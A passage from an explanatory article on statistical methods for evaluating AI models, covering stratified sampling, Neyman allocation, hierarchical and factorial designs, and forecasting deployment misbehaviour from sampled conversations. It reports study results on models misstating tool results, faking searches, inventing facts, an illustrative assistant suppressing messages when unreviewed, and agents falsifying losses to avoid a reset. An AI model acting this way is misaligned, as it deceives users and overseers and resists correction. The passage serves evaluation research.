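Here a is the AI model's ability and b is how easy the question is compared with the average. The analyst estimates a separate a for each AI model but treats the values of b as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's width. The analyst can then use this width to draw conclusions about questions outside the test. Engineers who test military equipment use the same idea. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that treating each day's conditions as a random deviation from an overall average lets them generalize beyond the few days of a trial.

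Generalized accuracy is then the average of p over the whole bell curve, which can differ considerably from p on a typical question. If a is 1.5 and the curve has a standard deviation of 2, the AI model has an 82% chance of answering a question of average difficulty correctly but scores about 72% across the population of questions, because hard questions lower the average more than easy ones can raise it.

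Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy. The simple average had the widest intervals, averaging repeated answers narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions, such as the bell curve, but analysts can check some of these against the data.

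The analysis also estimated the difficulty of every question. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, either because people and models struggle with different things or because the labels were poor even for people. Supporters of random sampling see this as a reason to be wary of relying on experts to choose the hard cases.

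Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show why the source of the variation matters. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. Repeating the table questions would therefore add relatively little information compared with asking new ones, whereas repeats would remove more of the noise on the logic task.

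However, a mixed model cannot show that a benchmark's questions were sampled fairly from any population. If the benchmark leaves out a whole kind of question, the data won't show the omission. To replace the imagined population with a real one, evaluators need a record of what people actually ask.

### Drawing tests from real conversations

AI companies have such records. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a safety report released with the model in August 2025, described a new test set of long conversations modelled on real use, called "Production Benchmarks". OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, rather than sampling traffic at random, and its later system cards warn that the error rates do not represent average use.

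OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives results from both kinds of test. GPT-5.5 produced disallowed harassment in 17.8% of cases on the hard conversations. On conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, it did so in an estimated 0.056% of responses, a rate about 300 times lower. Only the second figure estimates how often ordinary use leads to harassment.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI makes such estimates. The team draws user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each message, it deletes everything that follows and has the new model write the next response. An automated grader checks the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for kinds that nobody has listed. After the release, the team runs the same grader on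 real traffic and compares the rates with its estimates.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from employees, business accounts, the API and the coding product Codex. The target distribution was therefore only part of ChatGPT use, and the rates may not hold for the rest.

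### How well the forecasts held up

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, based on conversations with GPT-5.2. All rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
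| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21 and predicted a fall when the rate tripled. Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast for the models in the study was off by a factor of 1.5.

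Williams and colleagues compared the method with forecasts from the deliberately hard conversations. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half between one model and the next. The random sample predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the hard conversations did so in 7. Three of the six misses by the hard conversations concerned extremist content, which none of the models produced in those conversations, so there was no difference from which to predict a direction.

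The team had preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. The forecasts were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but not on average, so the data did not support the hypothesis. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. But selecting those categories puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, and nobody can know before a release which ones they will be. A company may still prefer a method that gives some warning of large changes, even if it does worse when little changes.

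To check whether the sampled conversations had caused the large errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own traffic. These were the right conversations, so any gap beyond chance between the replayed and real rates had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors did come from the simulation, for instance because the testers' software differed from what users had. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the random sample of conversations had worked fairly well.

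OpenAI has since changed the simulation. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the median gap between replayed and real rates for GPT-5.5 was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deceptive and similar behaviour. Because of the changes, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. When it simulated GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in the same way, it expected about the same overall rate of disallowed content from both. The lower forecast for harassment, 8.6 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.6 compared with 56 per 100,000 in the previous card, therefore may not reflect a large improvement.

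The best evidence that random traffic can reveal unforeseen failures comes from calculator hacking, a behaviour that GPT-5.1 introduced before anyone had a test for it. Williams and colleagues found afterwards that an audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. However, this is a single, fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. They assumed that the audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. In a sample that large, a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would appear about 20 times on average, and at least ten times with 99.5% probability. If their assumption is right, the audit is good evidence against new behaviours more common than that.

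### Public conversations and coding agents

Researchers outside the AI companies rarely have access to private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried using public ones. They took a random sample of about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and had recent OpenAI models write new final responses. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. GPT-5.1 also hacked its calculator in the WildChat tests at about the rate seen in real use, although the conversations predate the model by more than a year.

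Individual forecasts could be much less accurate, and Sheahan and Carroll needed a margin of about a factor of 11 in either direction to include 95% of the WildChat forecasts. The errors were largest for behaviours connected with tools and long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Agents are difficult to test this way even with private data. Replaying an agent's task on live systems could cause the damage that testers want to predict, and replaying it without those systems changes what the agent sees. To avoid this, OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the code and the record of the original task. When Williams and colleagues gave a model pairs of real and simulated continuations, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the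 50% expected from guessing. For GPT-5.6, the figure was 42%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, whose work may differ a great deal from that of its customers. OpenAI made the same point about similar tests of earlier models.

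### Uniform draws depend on the list

Testers who have no usage data often list the possible configurations and draw from the list with equal chances. The designer of the list has then already decided how much each kind of situation counts, even though the method may seem neutral.

Suppose the email assistant suppresses the crucial message in 2% of runs when the manager reviews its choices and in 10% when the manager does not. A uniform draw over these two levels gives an average of 6%. Now suppose a colleague splits "no review" into three levels: the manager is on holiday, is in meetings all day, or never opens the folder. The assistant behaves the same way in all three, but the average rises to 8% because unreviewed situations now make up three quarters of the draw instead of half. If only one manager in ten skips the review in practice, the rate in use is 2.8%.

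The list can also change the measured effect of other factors. If a stated goal adds four percentage points when nobody reviews the assistant and nothing when somebody does, its average effect is two points on the first list and three on the second. The same applies to studies that draw the levels of many factors at random. Järviniemi and colleagues drew theirs fairly, but the average effects still depend on which levels they listed.

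Philosophers of probability know this problem from the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give possibilities equal probabilities when they have no reason to think one more likely than another. The probabilities they assign depend on how they divide up the possibilities.

Supporters of random sampling can accept all this and reply that the equal weights cause the problem. If usage data show that 10% of managers skip the review, splitting that level into three leaves its total weight at 10% and the average at 2.8%. Without such data, testers can publish each level with its weight and result, so that a hospital or law firm can apply its own weights. Readers can then at least see the judgement behind the weights, which would otherwise be hidden in the list.

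Sampling from usage data still requires choosing a unit and a period. OpenAI samples by message, so a person who sends fifty messages counts fifty times as much as someone who sends one. This is right for estimating the failure rate per response, but not the share of people who encounter a failure. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical behaviour, the rate often varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. They suggest using the most recent conversations.

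Past use is least helpful when a system can do something new. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as able to find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. People had little reason to ask weaker models for this, so a random sample of their conversations would probably contain few such requests. New tools, new kinds of customers and world events also change what people ask, and a company's first product has no past traffic. Williams and colleagues warn that their results provide little evidence about sudden jumps in what a model can do. A forecast for such a model depends on someone's judgement about future use, and a random sample from the wrong population will give a precise but misleading estimate.

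### Most runs find nothing

Even when the sample comes from the right population, most randomly sampled responses contain no failures. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 responses, so testers had to generate and grade about 27,000 responses for each case they found. At the rate estimated for GPT-5.5, collecting 100 examples of harassment to study would take about 180,000 random responses, compared with about 560 responses from the deliberately hard conversations.

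OpenAI answers that computing power is easier to add than human effort. Nobody has to write the prompts, and the same responses can be used to test for all 20 behaviours and for others that someone thinks of later. This approach works for failures that are uncommon but not extremely rare. The company does not expect its simulations to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million, yet it could happen every day in a popular product. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day.

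To solve this, Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions sample more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely, instead of drawing ever larger random samples, and then correct the rates for the imbalance. Testers would need some idea of which conversations those are.

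## The case for dividing tests into strata

Testers usually have some idea of where trouble is likely, even if they can't predict individual failures. The makers of the email assistant might expect more suppressed messages on mornings when the inbox is overflowing and the manager is demanding results. Stratified sampling lets them use these expectations without relying on them to be right, because they still draw situations at random within each stratum. If they guess wrong about which stratum is worse, they lose precision, but their average remains unbiased.

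### The stratified estimate and its variance

Let W be a stratum's share of the target distribution and r the failure rate that testers measure in it. The estimate of the overall rate is the sum over all strata

Σ W r

If the shares are correct and every stratum gets at least one random run, this estimate is unbiased however the testers split the runs. Its variance is

Σ W²σ² / n

where n is the number of runs in a stratum and σ² is the variance of outcomes within it. For a yes-or-no outcome with true rate p, σ² is p(1 − p).

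**Proportional allocation** gives each stratum runs in proportion to its weight W. With N runs in total, the variance is Σ Wσ² / N. A simple random sample has the same variance plus an extra term, Σ W(p − P)² / N, where P is the overall rate. The extra term arises because a random sample may include too many or too few mornings from a stratum with a high failure rate. Proportional allocation removes this source of error, so apart from rounding it cannot do worse than random sampling.

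**Neyman allocation**, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, makes the variance as small as possible. One more run in a stratum reduces the variance by W²σ² / [n(n + 1)], or roughly (Wσ/n)². If this reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, testers could improve the estimate by moving a run there. At the best split, Wσ/n is therefore the same everywhere, which means that n is proportional to Wσ. The variance is then

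(Σ Wσ)² / N

A stratum gets more runs if it is large or if its outcomes are hard to predict. If runs cost more in some strata, testers divide Wσ (the stratum's share of the population times the standard deviation of its outcomes) by the square root of the cost per run, so a stratum whose runs cost four times as much gets half as many as an otherwise identical stratum.

### An example with 4,000 runs

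Suppose 90% of mornings are ordinary and 10% are stressful, and the assistant suppresses the crucial message on 0.2% of ordinary mornings and 5% of stressful ones. The overall suppression rate is 0.68%. With 4,000 runs, the designs compare as follows.

| Design | Ordinary runs | Stressful runs | Standard error (points) | Variance relative to random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | about 3,600 | about 400 | 0.130 | 100% |
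| Proportional | 3,600 | 400 | 0.128 | 97% |
| Equal | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.102 | 62% |
| Neyman | 2,594 | 1,406 | 0.098 | 57% |

Proportional allocation reduces the variance by only 3% because failures are rare in both strata, so most of the noise comes from whether individual runs fail rather than from the mix of mornings in the sample. Neyman allocation reduces it by 43% and gives the stressful mornings 35% of the runs. It samples them at almost five times the rate of ordinary mornings because their outcomes have a standard deviation of 21.8 points, compared with 4.5. Random sampling would need about 7,000 runs to match the precision of Neyman allocation.

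When outcomes are common, though, proportional allocation can provide most of the gain. If a model is right 90% of the time on half of a test's questions and 20% of the time on the other half, proportional allocation halves the variance and Neyman allocation reduces it only slightly more.

All these figures depend on knowing the shares. If 20% of mornings were stressful, the true rate would be 1.16%, but testers who assumed 10% would get about 0.68% however many runs they made. Classifying a morning takes less work than running and scoring it. A random sample of 2,000 mornings would give the 10% share a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which would add very little to the error in the overall rate.

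### An effect inside one stratum

Stratifying helps most when the question is about a single stratum. Suppose a stated goal raises the suppression rate on stressful mornings from 5% to 8% and has no effect on ordinary ones. The testers split their 4,000 runs equally between mornings with a goal and mornings without one.

If they draw the mornings at random, each group contains about 200 stressful ones, and comparing those has only a 23% chance of detecting the effect. Comparing the overall rates has even less power, 18%, because the ordinary mornings dilute the effect to 0.3 points. Reaching 80% power requires about 1,060 stressful mornings per group, according to the two-rate formula. Random sampling would need about 21,200 runs in total to produce that many.

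Testers who stratify can reach 80% power with the original 4,000 runs by assigning 1,060 stressful and 940 ordinary mornings to each group. They don't need to know how common stressful mornings are to make this comparison. In the group without a goal, this split still gives the overall rate a variance 36% lower than under random sampling. The Neyman split from the table, which is best for the overall rate, would give 63% power for the effect. Testers therefore need to decide which question matters most before they divide the runs.

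### Strata from a model's confidence

The email testers chose their strata by thinking about the product. On a benchmark, testers can use signals from a model instead. Labels, which are people's judgements of whether an answer is right, are often scarce in this work. When they are, n is the number of labelled answers instead of the number of runs.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped models' answers by the confidence reported for each one. The reported confidence was often much too high, but this does not bias a stratified estimate, because confidence only determines the groups. They then simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, repeating each design 5,000 times. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points for proportional allocation and 2.41 for Neyman allocation using the groups'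 true standard deviations.

An equal split had a typical error of 4.56 points, much worse than the error of about 2.8 points from a simple random sample of 200 answers without strata. GPT-5.5 put most of its answers in one or two confidence groups, so the equal split put most of the labels in groups that hardly affected the average. The equal split did well in the email example only because the small stratum there was also much noisier than the large one.

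*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to predict where a larger model's results will vary. The small model answers every question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum, and the rest go into four strata according to how much the answers differ in meaning. The agreement within a stratum then stands in for the unknown σ. Testers label a random sample from each stratum and weight the results by stratum size.

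The team compared ways of dividing between 50 and 800 labels among the strata, using 3,000 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a general-knowledge test. The table gives each design's mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true score) relative to uniform random sampling. The "oracle" uses the true standard deviations, which testers would not know in practice.

| Allocation across the five strata | Error relative to uniform sampling |
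|---|---|
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Neyman, with the small model's estimates | 83.7% |
| Neyman, with the true values (oracle) | 82.8% |

Dividing the questions by difficulty and ignoring the variances saved about 9%, and using the small model's estimates saved about another 8 points. The gap between the last two rows is too small to mean much. With 100 labels, the practical method beat the oracle by five points, which must be simulation noise.

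Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation so that strata where the small model always agrees with itself still get labels. A yes-or-no outcome can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so no stratum is labelled at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another. Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same precision. These figures don't include the computing for the small model's answers. The method also assumes that similar questions are difficult for both models.

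### Adding automatic scores

Many testers already have an automatic grader that can score every answer cheaply but makes mistakes. **Prediction-powered** methods combine its scores with a smaller number of human labels. The basic estimate is

average automatic score on all answers + average of (human label − automatic score) on the labelled answers

The second part corrects the grader's bias. When there are many more automatic scores than labels, the variance of the estimate depends mainly on how much the grader's errors vary, rather than how much the outcomes vary. Suppose 5% of runs are failures, and a monitor misses a fifth of the failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other runs. If the monitor scores 100,000 runs and people check a random 1,000 of them, the variance is about two thirds lower than with the human labels alone.

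Stratifying by the automatic score captures much of the benefit of using the score to correct the estimate. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared the two approaches on human ratings of model responses and on AttributedQA, where people judged whether cited evidence supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems. Without score strata, the correction reduced the squared error on the preference ratings by roughly 5% to 38%. After the team divided the answers into ten score strata and sampled proportionally, even the best possible linear correction reduced it by only another 1% to 5%. The team recommends starting with proportional sampling within score strata, which requires no fitted correction.

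Using the scores to set unequal quotas was riskier. Across the 19 systems, squared error ranged from 49.5% lower than under proportional allocation to 71.7% higher. In the worst case, the grader's scores implied near certainty that the answers in its top stratum were supported, so the formula cut that stratum from 25 labels to five. People accepted only 77% of those answers, which shows that an overconfident grader can leave too few labels in a stratum where the answers vary.

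A judge's overall accuracy also poorly predicts how many human labels it will save. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers on MMLU-Pro and calculated each judge's error rates from the benchmark's answer key. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly. But GPT-5.5 answers about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often. Correcting for Claude Sonnet 5's errors would take about four times as many human labels as checking a random sample directly. Only 6 of the 56 pairings would save any labels, even ignoring the cost of running the judge.

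### When a pilot finds no failures

Testers who have no useful scores can estimate each σ from a **pilot**, a small first round of runs in every stratum. If failures are rare, testers who put the pilot's estimates directly into Neyman's formula can allocate runs badly.

Suppose the email testers start with a pilot of 50 runs in each stratum. Ordinary mornings will show no failures in 90% of such pilots, while stressful ones will usually show at least one. In about 84% of pilots, failures will therefore appear only in the stressful stratum. The estimated variance for ordinary mornings is then zero, so the formula allocates all 3,900 remaining runs to stressful mornings.

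The testers now estimate the failure rate on ordinary mornings as zero, based on 50 runs, and the overall rate as about 0.5%. Their 95% interval for the overall rate would run from about 0.43% to 0.57%, which excludes the true rate of 0.68%. The testers have stopped looking for failures on ordinary mornings, where about a quarter of the assistant's failures happen.

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, measured how serious this mistake can be. They simulated a model with error rates from 2% to 35% across five strata, with the lowest rate in the largest stratum. One rule used a pilot to set all the remaining quotas, and its squared error was 4 to 38 times the oracle's. Another updated its estimates after every observation and always sampled the stratum that seemed to offer the largest reduction in variance. Its squared error was 5 to 79 times the oracle's. Equal allocation, which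 uses no estimates, never had a squared error more than 50% above the oracle's.

A test on real online comments divided a text classifier's decisions into five strata by confidence. The rule that updated after every observation had 1.8 times the oracle's error with 100 labels and 34 times with 2,000. The oracle's error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the rule's error barely fell with twenty times as many. The rule assigned 1,506 of the 2,000 labels to the least confident stratum, compared with the oracle's 703.

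### How to avoid starving a stratum

The simplest protection is a minimum number of runs for each stratum. If testers allocate the first half of their runs proportionally, every stratum gets at least half its proportional share. The variance then cannot be more than about twice that of a fully proportional design, however they allocate the second half. In the email example, ordinary mornings would get 1,800 of the first 2,000 runs. Even if all of the remaining 2,000 went to stressful mornings, the variance would be 34% lower than under random sampling.

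Morikawa and colleagues recommend minimums for another reason. Neyman allocation is designed to estimate a single average, so it may give few runs to a small group of people even when failures in that group matter a great deal.

Testers can also avoid estimates of exactly zero by adding half a success and half a failure to each pilot, as Choi and colleagues do. With no failures in 50 ordinary runs and two in 50 stressful ones, the estimated rates become 1.0% and 4.9%. The stressful stratum then gets about 20% of the runs. This is less than the ideal 35%, but the variance is still about a third lower than under random sampling.

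A more cautious option is to replace each estimated variance with an upper confidence bound. After 50 runs without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate, so testers initially keep most of the runs on ordinary mornings. As results come in, the bound falls and testers can move runs elsewhere. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind for deciding how often an automatic judge should score each answer.

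**Posterior sampling** uses random draws in place of a bound. For each stratum, the software keeps a probability distribution over σ², given the results so far. Before each run, it draws one value per stratum, calculates W²σ² / [n(n + 1)] with those values, and picks the stratum with the largest result. A stratum with few runs has a wide distribution, so the software sometimes draws a high variance for it and gives it another run even if it has shown no failures. *TS-Neyman* uses this method. The method's squared error stayed within about 15% of the oracle's in the simulation with rare errors and within about 8% on the online comments.

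Adaptive quotas can also bias a stratum's estimated rate, and therefore the final average, if testers simply pool all the runs in the stratum. When a pilot with some failures leads to many more runs and a pilot with none leads to few, the results affect how much each run counts. Choi and colleagues avoid this by counting the pilot answers as they are and using only the second round to estimate the rate among the answers that the pilot left out.

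In the AttributedQA experiments, Liu and colleagues spent about a fifth of their labels on a pilot. With an estimator like Choi's, which avoids the bias, the resulting quotas did not beat proportional sampling on any of the 19 systems. Pooling all the labels beat proportional sampling on 14 systems but introduced biases of up to 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. A pilot is therefore worth considering mainly when the strata differ greatly and the budget is large enough to estimate their differences.

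### A separate stratum for every question

*Speculative Evaluation* treats each question on a fixed benchmark as its own stratum, which is the finest division possible. All questions count equally, but those with success rates near 50% need the most repeats.

Shen and colleagues first run a short pilot on every question to estimate the variances. With an average budget of 16 runs per question, for example, the pilot uses six. They then give each question at least one new run, with more for the noisy ones. To avoid bias, they decide before testing how much weight to give the pilot average and the second-round average.

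The team tested this on six Qwen models and 18 groups of questions in mathematics, science and coding. They first collected 1,024 answers from each model to each question to estimate the success rates almost exactly. They then simulated smaller evaluations for 107 combinations of model and question group. Compared with equal repeats, the method reduced the variance by an average of 12.8% with 8 runs per question and 33.6% with 64. An oracle would have reduced it by about 60%.

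A version that used the raw pilot variances reduced the variance by only 6% to 9%, even though the team chose its settings with hindsight. That version already gave every question at least one new run, so a one-run minimum does little to fix false zeros. Most of the improvement came from keeping the variance estimates above zero. Sharing information between questions, as the full method does, added about 2 percentage points with 8 runs per question and less than 1 with 64.

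The full method did worse than equal repeats on one combination, by at most 2.4%. In that combination, the model nearly always passed or nearly always failed 96 of the 100 problems, and the short pilot could not reliably identify the few noisy ones. Adaptive testing can also take longer, because the second round depends on the pilot's results. The team reduced the delay by starting likely second-round runs early and discarding those it didn't need. With this change, the method reached the same precision faster than equal repeats when there were 16 or more runs per question, but more slowly when there were 8.

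These savings apply to benchmark accuracy but do little for generalized accuracy. If difficulty varies evenly from 0 to 1 and each question gets eight runs, a 12.8% reduction in the noise from repeats lowers the variance of the generalized accuracy estimate by less than 3%.

### Sharing information between thin strata

Each feature that testers use to define strata multiplies the number of strata, so each stratum quickly ends up with few runs. If the email testers have 400 runs and want a separate failure rate for each of twenty industries, each industry gets only 20 runs. One more or one fewer failure then changes an industry's measured rate by five percentage points.

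A **hierarchical model** makes such estimates steadier by assuming that the strata resemble one another to some degree. In a simple version, an industry with f failures in n runs gets the estimate

(f + km) / (n + k)

where m is the average rate across industries and k expresses how similar they are. The analyst estimates both m and k from all the results together. The formula treats the other industries as if they supplied k extra runs at the average rate, so an industry with few runs moves a long way towards the average and one with many runs hardly moves.

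Suppose m is 4% and k is 50. An industry with no failures in 20 runs gets an estimate of 2.9% instead of zero, and one with four failures gets 8.6% instead of 20%. If the true rates vary around the average as the model assumes, this adjustment reduces the typical error for an industry from 4.3 percentage points to 2.3.

HiBayES, a framework that UK AISI researchers introduced in 2025, applies this idea to AI evaluations. It fits regression models to results with several levels, such as runs within tasks and tasks within subject areas, and gives a range of plausible values for each level. Its developers designed it partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 results. The mixed models that NIST recommends share information in the same way.

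Sharing information across strata gives misleading estimates when one stratum differs from the rest for a reason that the model leaves out. Suppose the assistant suppresses 20% of crucial messages in hospitals because it confuses them with automated alerts. With 20 hospital runs, the average estimate for hospitals would be 8.6%, less than half the true rate. The more alike the other industries are, the larger k becomes and the closer the hospital estimate moves to their average. With 200 hospital runs, the estimate would average 16.8%, so enough data from the unusual stratum eventually corrects the error. Testers who worry about exceptions can publish the raw counts next to the model's estimates, or estimate hospitals separately if they have a reason to expect a difference.

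The results can also depend on which strata or tasks the analyst assumes are related. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, analysed the same results from seven language models on eight tasks using two different maps of the skills involved. Under the first map, a model that did badly at recommending films had to be weak at social reasoning. The second added knowledge of the world as a separate skill, which could explain the same mistakes, and the models' scores for social reasoning were markedly higher under it.

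The same difficulty arises when testers define strata by combining many factors. Twelve two-level factors would create 4,096 strata, so the 4,000 runs in the email example would not provide one for each. A hierarchical model could still estimate a rate for the empty strata by assuming that each factor has much the same effect regardless of the levels of the others. If the assistant fails only when two particular levels occur together, and no run contains both, the estimate will not reflect that failure.

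## The case for planned combinations of factors

Suppose the email assistant suppresses messages mostly when it has a stated goal and nobody reviews its choices. Testers who study the goal in one experiment and the review in another may never test the assistant with a stated goal and no review. In a **factorial design**, testers plan in advance to run every level of each factor with every level of the others. The statistician Ronald Fisher promoted such designs for farm trials in the 1920s.

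### Two factors in one experiment

Two factors with two levels each give four configurations. Say the testers run each one 1,000 times and the true suppression rates are:

| | Manager reviews | No review |
|---|---|---|
| No stated goal | 2% | 4% |
| Stated goal | 4% | 10% |

A stated goal adds 2 percentage points when the manager reviews the assistant's choices and 6 points when nobody does. The goal's **main effect** is the average of these two effects, 4 points. The **interaction** is the difference between them, which here is also 4 points.

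The testers use all 4,000 runs to measure both main effects. They compare the 2,000 runs in the bottom row with the 2,000 in the top row to measure the effect of the goal, then regroup the same runs by column to measure the effect of the review. Two separate experiments with the same precision would take 8,000 runs. The testers can add a third factor without adding runs, for example by making the crucial message long in half the runs of each configuration. With twelve balanced factors, they would still compare 2,000 runs with 2,000 for each factor.

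Testing extra factors has a small drawback, because it raises the chance of a false positive. If none of the twelve factors has any effect, there is a 46% chance that at least one of twelve independent tests will look significant at the usual 5% level. Testers who set a stricter threshold to bring that chance back to 5% need about 75% more runs, compared with twelve times as many for twelve separate experiments.

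A main effect can mislead when the interaction is large. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) describes a 2×2 experiment in which five models received prompts in English or Norwegian and answered in either language, with 337 answers per configuration. Norwegian answers were about 224 words shorter than English ones when the prompt was in English, but about 76 words longer when it was in Norwegian. Averaging these differences gives a main effect of about 74 fewer words for Norwegian answers, which is wrong for both prompt languages.

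### Changing one factor at a time

Many evaluators instead fix a baseline configuration and change one factor at a time. With twelve two-level factors and 4,000 runs, they would have thirteen groups (the baseline and twelve variants) of about 308 runs each. If about 5% of runs fail, each estimated effect has a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 0.7 points in a balanced factorial design. Matching that precision would take 6.5 times as many runs, or about five times as many if they gave the baseline more than an equal share.

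This method suits a company that wants to know how changing one setting would affect an existing product. But it measures each effect only at the baseline, and the effect may differ when other settings change.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, put language-model agents in dilemmas where breaking the rules would serve an employer or keep the agent running. For example, a financial agent could falsify its losses to avoid a reset. The team measured how often the agent ended the task with a harmful action. With one model, Qwen3-235B, they changed five factors one at a time from each of two baselines. In one baseline, the software blocked harmful actions when the agent first tried them, and in the other it gave a strong warning but let the agent proceed.

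| Change from the baseline | Baseline with blocking | Baseline with warnings |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline rate) | 79.7% | 70.3% |
| Low stakes instead of high | −11.3 points | +17.9 points |
| Instructions to maximise overall welfare | −22.9 | +28.4 |
| Instructions to be loyal and obedient | −9.8 | +22.6 |
| Instructions to follow rules strictly | −7.8 | −4.7 |
| Goal implied instead of stated outright | −18.0 | −26.1 |
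| Agent told that it is responsible | −16.9 | −12.7 |
| Agent told that the user is responsible | +8.5 | +6.6 |

Three of the seven changes had opposite effects in the two experiments. A team using only the first baseline might have recommended telling agents to maximise overall welfare, while a team using only the second would have warned against it.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the strictness of the feedback explains the reversals. They may be right, but their data can't establish it. The first experiment also included a variant with warnings instead of blocking, nominally the same configuration as the second experiment's baseline. The agent took the harmful action in 90.8% of runs with this variant, compared with 70.3% in the second experiment. Something else must have differed between the experiments, and it could also have caused the reversals.

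A full factorial design would have had 216 configurations, while each of these experiments had eleven. But the team could have tested their explanation with only four configurations by crossing the type of feedback with the instruction to maximise welfare and running all four in one experiment, in random order. Any unnoticed change in the software or the model would then have affected all four about equally.

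### The cost of measuring an interaction

Let σ² be the variance of a single outcome and m the number of runs in each of the four configurations of a 2×2 design. Each measured rate has a variance of σ²/m. The interaction is

(rate with both − rate with B only) − (rate with A only − rate with neither)

The interaction adds or subtracts four independent rates, so its variance is 4σ²/m. A main effect is half the sum of the same two differences. Halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so a main effect has variance σ²/m. The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of a main effect.

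Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size. If the interaction is half as large, it takes sixteen times as many. In the email example, detecting the 4-point main effect with 80% power takes about 910 runs in total, and detecting the 4-point interaction takes about 3,650. A 2-point interaction would take about 14,600 if the outcomes were equally noisy. A three-way interaction (the amount by which a third factor changes a two-way interaction) has four times the standard error of a main effect.

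An evaluation with enough runs to detect main effects will often miss interactions, and its users may wrongly conclude that the factors act independently. Testers who care about a particular interaction should choose a sample size large enough to detect it.

They also need to decide how to express it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, tested how often agents behave badly when something threatens their goals and when they have an opportunity to misbehave. They ran ten models with both features, with only one of them, and with neither. These are the rates for four of the models:

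| Model | Neither | Opportunity only | Threat only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7% | 35.1% | 14.1% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% | 18.4% | 6.7% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5% | 18.1% | 2.3% | 14.3% |

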